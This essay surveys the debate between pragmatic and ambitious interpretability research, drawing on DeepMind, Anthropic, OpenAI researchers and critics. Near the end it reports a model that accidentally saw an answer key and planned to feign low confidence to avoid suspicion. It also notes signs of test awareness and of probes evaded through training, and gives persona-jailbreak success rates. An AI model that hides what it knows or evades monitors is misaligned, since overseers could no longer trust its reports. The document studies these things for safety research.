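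The table uses Nanda's three timescales to show which of this project's goals the clue would have changed. Nanda did not describe the project in those terms himself.

| Goal (illustration) | Before the "Wait" clue | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Project goal, months | Understand what reasoning training teaches | Unchanged |
| Sub-goal, weeks | Find where the two models differ | Test whether the base model lacks only timing |
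| Objective, days | Measure the divergence at each token | Let the base model continue from "Wait" |

Google DeepMind treats the project goal here as the North Star and the hybrid as a proxy task found later. The setting already mattered for safety, so the team thinks the task only had to test the insight convincingly, without a separate link to AGI.

### Two more cases

Another MATS project used SAEs to study hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. The researchers came across latents that seemed to be active only when the model knew something about the person or thing in the prompt, and others that seemed to be active only when it didn't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that steering with these latents could make the model invent facts when it would otherwise have refused to answer, or claim not to know the answers to simple questions.

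Many crude interventions can stop a model saying "I don't know", so the task would be easy to cheat on as a benchmark. The Google DeepMind team found the result convincing because the latents were found without any reference to refusal. The SAEs also came from the base model, yet the directions affected the chat model, which Ferrando and colleagues take as a sign that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The DeepMind team values the project more as evidence that SAEs can help researchers make discoveries than for what it revealed about hallucination.

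The case for having a goal early comes from the DeepMind team's work with transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning. The transcripts are a robustly useful setting because anything the model picked up in that training should appear in them, but it was not obvious what to do with them. The team tried two North Stars. One was to discover strange behaviour in future models, and the proxy task was to find it in Gemini 3 Pro. The other was to learn whether reinforcement learning makes models aware of being tested, so the team looked for signs of such awareness in the transcripts. They found some, along with what looked like frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

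The Google DeepMind team reports that its work was much less productive before it had a North Star in mind, though this is only the team's impression, and it offers no comparison between similar projects. In his talk, however, Nanda used the same transcripts to show how messing around in a good setting turns up "cool stuff". The two accounts are compatible if curiosity led the team to the odd findings and a goal helped it decide which ones to pursue.

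The transcripts are also its example of a tentative proxy task. The researcher picks a provisional task in a useful setting, works on it for a few days, and then keeps or replaces it. Google DeepMind often recommends this over exploring purely out of curiosity, especially to people early in their careers, because free exploration depends more on judgement they have not yet developed. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which has that judgement and early access to new models, works with fewer restrictions.

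### Advice to new researchers

Nanda calls this judgement research taste. It includes choosing good problems and sensing which anomalies matter and which experiments will give a clear answer. He thinks people mostly learn it, but slowly, because feedback on a choice of problem can take months, compared with minutes for a piece of code. He therefore tells beginners to borrow a problem from a mentor or extend an existing paper, and to start by practising the skills that get quick feedback.

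Researchers can speed up the slow part by predicting what a mentor will say before asking, then working out why they were wrong. They can also guess a paper's methods and results before reading on. Nanda warns that people tend to become confident in their ideas well before that confidence is justified. He thinks it can be useful to pursue one or two such ideas and watch them fail.

*How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* gives a timetable for this. Newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they review what they learned and what they would do differently, and they should then move to another project unless the current one is going really well. This rule is stricter than the time-box, where the researcher needs only a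 proxy task to continue.

The safety goal matters less early in this timetable than later. When a beginner asked how to tell whether a question was worth studying, Nanda replied that this was a matter of taste and that newcomers should not care about it yet. An early project is mostly for learning, so a poor choice does little harm.

The guide has changed little since. Nanda added a pointer to the pragmatic posts in December 2025, but in July 2026 the guide was still dated 2 September 2025, and its recommendations of AI models are now well out of date. The newer approach is clearer in his mentoring. MATS's *Summer 2026* programme page describes his approach as pragmatic and limits the work to problems that people can study on today's models. He had mentored about 60 people through MATS by then.

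Nanda warns that different people need opposite advice. Those who drift into rabbit holes need deadlines and practice at giving up. Others plan endlessly while waiting for a perfect opportunity, and reflecting further on the North Star could make things worse for them. He expects most people to know which group they belong to and asks them to ignore the other group's advice. One reader of the guide asked how many days or weeks to spend choosing a research area before learning the basics. Nanda answered that a weekend on a small project would probably teach them more about whether the field suited them than a lot of reading and thinking. The reader admitted to following one link after another, each time finding an article that recommended something else.

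## Whether a fixed goal costs important discoveries

Time limits and proxy tasks can keep a researcher from wasting months, but they can also stop someone just before an important discovery. Google DeepMind acknowledges this risk. Its case for the limits depends on what researchers want to achieve, how soon they need results, and what the rest of the field is already doing.

### What the advice assumes

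The Google DeepMind team argues for having a North Star on the premise that the main aim is for AGI to go well. It accepts that someone who mainly wants to understand neural networks has less use for a North Star or a theory of change, but still thinks that person should check their findings with objective tasks.

The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years. This time frame is a stronger reason to seek frequent feedback than to choose any particular goal. The team would want the feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually happens in shorter steps and that researchers who can check each step get more done for the same effort. It especially values work that could be useful in two to five years, since AGI might arrive that soon. Someone confident that AGI is decades away could still use the proxy tasks without the urgency.

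Neither premise shows that a particular researcher should change course. The team argues for that separately. It thinks curiosity-driven basic science is more common than its value warrants, because researchers enjoy it, so one more researcher would probably do more good with pragmatic work. This is the weakest part of the case. The team doesn't count how many people do each kind of work, and it admits finding it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The claim could also stop being true if enough people followed the advice. Curiosity-driven work would then be neglected, and by the same reasoning the next researcher should take it up.

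### Discoveries nobody could have planned

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to this way of reasoning. He argued that it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin would have struggled to predict how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they worked out their theories. Ngo thought that considering only plans that would produce results in ten years would have made things worse by giving them a sense of scarcity and tension.

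Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind safety researcher whom the post thanks for being right early about many of its points, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally prefer it. He listed several kinds of work, including monitoring models' written reasoning, that could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could know beforehand that they had solved the problem.

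Ngo and Shah disagree more about risk than about the history of science. Ngo thinks engineering work on safety may help with luck but can easily do harm. He wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he counts mechanistic interpretability as one of about two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good. Shah agrees that any one effort might backfire but expects engineering work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

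Ngo also worried about where a North Star might lead. Work on stopping models from acting differently in tests could begin as an attempt to fix them and end up producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He said pragmatic interpretability was not a central example of this problem. Still, a proxy task would not reveal the change, because the same experiment could serve both purposes.

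Ngo chose Newton and Darwin as examples knowing that they had succeeded. Many people have followed their curiosity for years and found little, and Newton himself spent years on alchemy. Google DeepMind similarly says that it is easier to persevere with a great idea than to work out which ideas are great.

The team nevertheless concedes to Ngo that basic science might have "heavier tails", meaning that a few undirected projects could produce insights far more valuable than anything people planned. Its members disagree about how much weight this deserves but agree that ideally some fraction of the field should explore out of pure curiosity. They also accept that a researcher can stay with one hard problem while trying a new approach every two weeks, and that some areas, such as designing new architectures, need longer. One commenter proposed a further exception for researchers who can explain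 why a proxy task is hard to find and why the work is worth doing anyway.

Another commenter asked whether curiosity had driven the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, but the field put this aside for deep learning and more easily measured results. That history complicates Ngo's argument, because the people who pursued measurable results built far more capable systems than their predecessors had, without understanding how those systems worked.

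### Galileo's telescope

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers Nanda's post with a story about Venetian glassmaking. David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, first told it at a workshop that December. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles. Bau compares these to pragmatic interpretability because they met an urgent need. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year and improved its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He used it to show Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

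A reader named Davi objected that Bau's account made Galileo sound idly curious. Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited a paragraph to give more of this background. Copernicus had proposed about sixty years earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun, and Galileo found the idea compelling.

The corrected story is a weaker argument against having a goal. Galileo had a question and an instrument that might help answer it, although he could not have guessed what he would see. But he had no practical reason for asking it, so he would have struggled to write a theory of change. His example supports letting some people pursue deep questions with no known use, which the DeepMind team already accepts.

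Bau also considers detecting deception less important than using interpretability to expand human knowledge, for example by teaching people things that AI systems have learned but no human knows. A researcher who shared that aim could still use a North Star, though a different one.

### Full understanding and how to measure it

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. In his personal post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao argues that fully understanding neural networks would make it much easier to tell whether a model is scheming. He compares this to debugging software. A programmer who makes a faulty program print messages learns a little from each run and may be misled, but a proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions they didn't know they were making.

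Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know whether it will work on a new system, or to get some warning before it fails. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models fairly closely, at least if they arrive soon. It also says that much existing interpretability work doesn't carry over to new systems anyway. For anyone who wants a lasting topic, it suggests superposition, where networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them.

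Gao agrees with Nanda that a field needs good feedback, but thinks ambitious work can have its own. One measure is feature quality, which a researcher can test by describing when a component of the network is active, then using only that description to predict the component's activations on new text. The researcher then replaces the real activations with the predicted ones. If the description is good enough, the model performs as well as before.

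The other measure is circuit faithfulness. A circuit is a small part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour. To test it, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Gao's group did this by replacing each outside activation with its average:

aᵢ → āᵢ for every component i outside the circuit

They averaged over all the model's training text, not just examples of the task. This is stricter, because an average over task examples preserves whatever those examples have in common, which might help the circuit. Causal scrubbing is stricter still, because it swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

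Interpretability has progressed by these standards. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out that "Mary" should come next in text like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it did not explain the network's MLP layers, where its neurons are. Gao reports that his group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, his group trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

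Gao also admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao wants the field to give more credit to papers that meet a stricter standard, even when their results look no more impressive. But a measure on which everything scores zero can't show whether a new method is better than an old one, and scores on a weaker measure might rise without researchers getting closer to full understanding. The DeepMind team had the same trouble with the reconstruction error of SAEs, and it thinks people should judge ambitious work by what they can do with it.

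A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding was attainable, since no person can hold all the detail in a large AI system. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if it aims only to give more reliable answers. Also, when a researcher disables one component of a network, others compensate, so experiments can understate what that component does. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different systems.

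*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an undated essay on a Stanford website, is more hopeful. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, and that biologists aren't discouraged by their harder task. But biologists have learned a great deal without fully understanding any organism, and that kind of partial understanding is closer to Nanda's view.

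A better argument for ambitious work is that an interpretability tool can stop working when developers train against it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, gives the example of a probe that detects the concept of cats in a model's activations. If developers penalise the model whenever its activations point in the direction the probe has learned, training can move the concept to a different direction. The probe then misses the concept, although the model still uses it. Another commenter on Gao's post thought that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade in this way and might let developers correct the underlying problem.

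### Training an AI to do the interpreting

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, takes a position between Nanda's and Gao's. It argues that pragmatic researchers underrate how much networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that full understanding is an indirect goal that may be impossible. It proposes training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the network's behaviour from its activations. With enough data, the assistant should become better than people at this kind of prediction.

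People still need to be able to use what the assistant learns. In Predictive Concept Decoders, one part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions using only that list. This gives researchers an objective score they can improve with more computing power. But the assistant would have the fuller understanding, and people would still need to check its answers.

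### "What is the Assistant?"

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more like the kind of researcher that Ngo and Bau have in mind. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team members take an interesting question and try probes, steering and whatever else occurs to them until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before then, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

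One example is a project that Christina Lu led with Lindsey as her mentor. It began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that a chatbot plays by default. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. The stricter version of Google DeepMind's time-box would have required them to stop after about a month unless they had a proxy task.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per character. They discarded answers that were out of character and averaged the activations over the rest to get vectors for the different roles. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

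The main direction was much the same in all three models. Roles like reviewer and consultant were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the end with the consultants, although it was nowhere near either extreme on the other leading directions. The researchers then defined an "Assistant Axis" more simply:

axis = average activations as the Assistant − average of the role vectors

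Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could find it by subtracting one average from another, and the resulting direction worked as well in their experiments as the one they had first found. This fits the DeepMind team's experience with simple methods. But the researchers had to explore before they knew the direction was worth looking for.

Lu and colleagues next used the axis to study long conversations, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature, even though nobody was trying to make them misbehave. Models that had moved away from the Assistant end were more likely to give a harmful answer on the next turn. The role also mattered, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant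 but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The objective task came last. The researchers wanted to keep a model near its usual position without making it less capable, so they set a floor, τ, for how far its activations h point along the axis v:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The formula raises h · v to τ if it is below that floor; otherwise the second term is zero and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this produced nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without the floor, such jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly three in ten would still succeed after a reduction of that size. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the 60% figure is probably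 somewhat too high.

The Google DeepMind team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if Lu's team had looked for a proxy task from the beginning. It says Lindsey's group can work under looser limits partly because the group is among the first to see inside new frontier models and has private training data, so it has plenty to discover. The other reason it gives is that the group's members have excellent research taste. The DeepMind team expects that most of its readers have neither advantage.

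Access to models doesn't explain this project's success very well, because Lu and colleagues ran their published experiments on models that anyone can download. Good taste and an experienced mentor are more plausible explanations. Google DeepMind also chose to describe the project after it had worked. To judge whether two weeks is too short, we would need to know how many similar projects spent two months exploring and found nothing.

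### The debate in 2026

Nanda appears to have held the same position in 2026, judging by his mentoring page. In May the blogger yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that this approach combines the disadvantages of two others, because researchers put in the extra effort of working with a model's internals and then have to compete with simpler methods that don't require it. According to yogesh, the projects that survive are those that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned something from them.

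The blogger's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that the text may describe reasoning that isn't there, and that nobody can trace a statement back to a particular part of the activations. The criticism applies better to this tool than to Google DeepMind's advice. The team tells researchers whose aim is understanding to test predictions, and cares less whether their methods beat rival ones.

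Such tools can still be informative. Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic using a similar one on Claude Mythos Preview after the model accidentally came across an answer key. The tool's output indicated that the model planned to express low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. The model did then give the correct answer with low confidence.

Another experiment on the same model supports Gao's warning about methods that nobody fully understands. Anthropic's researchers suppressed SAE latents for security risks and unsafe code, and the model behaved more aggressively. It had apparently been using those concepts to reason about risky actions and avoid them. The researchers found this by testing how the change affected the model's behaviour, as Nanda would recommend.

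The most encouraging results for ambitious interpretability came in the autumn. Cammarata reported that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that people can describe language model neurons concisely and use the descriptions to predict when the neurons will be active. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters highlighted another of their results, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The same writer cautioned that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether this applies to models with unpublished designs,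 though at least some of it probably does.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

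These findings are a long way from a full understanding, because being able to read individual neurons isn't enough to explain how a whole network works. But they show that it is worth returning to basic questions such as superposition. Cammarata came to doubt the usual account of superposition after many months of studying neurons and circuits, work that would have been hard to fit into a two-week time-box.

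Lindsey's team has moved closer to Nanda's priorities, though it continues some basic science. Lindsey argues that models are becoming harder to monitor from their written reasoning, and cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, even researchers who prefer simple tools will have more need to look inside the model.
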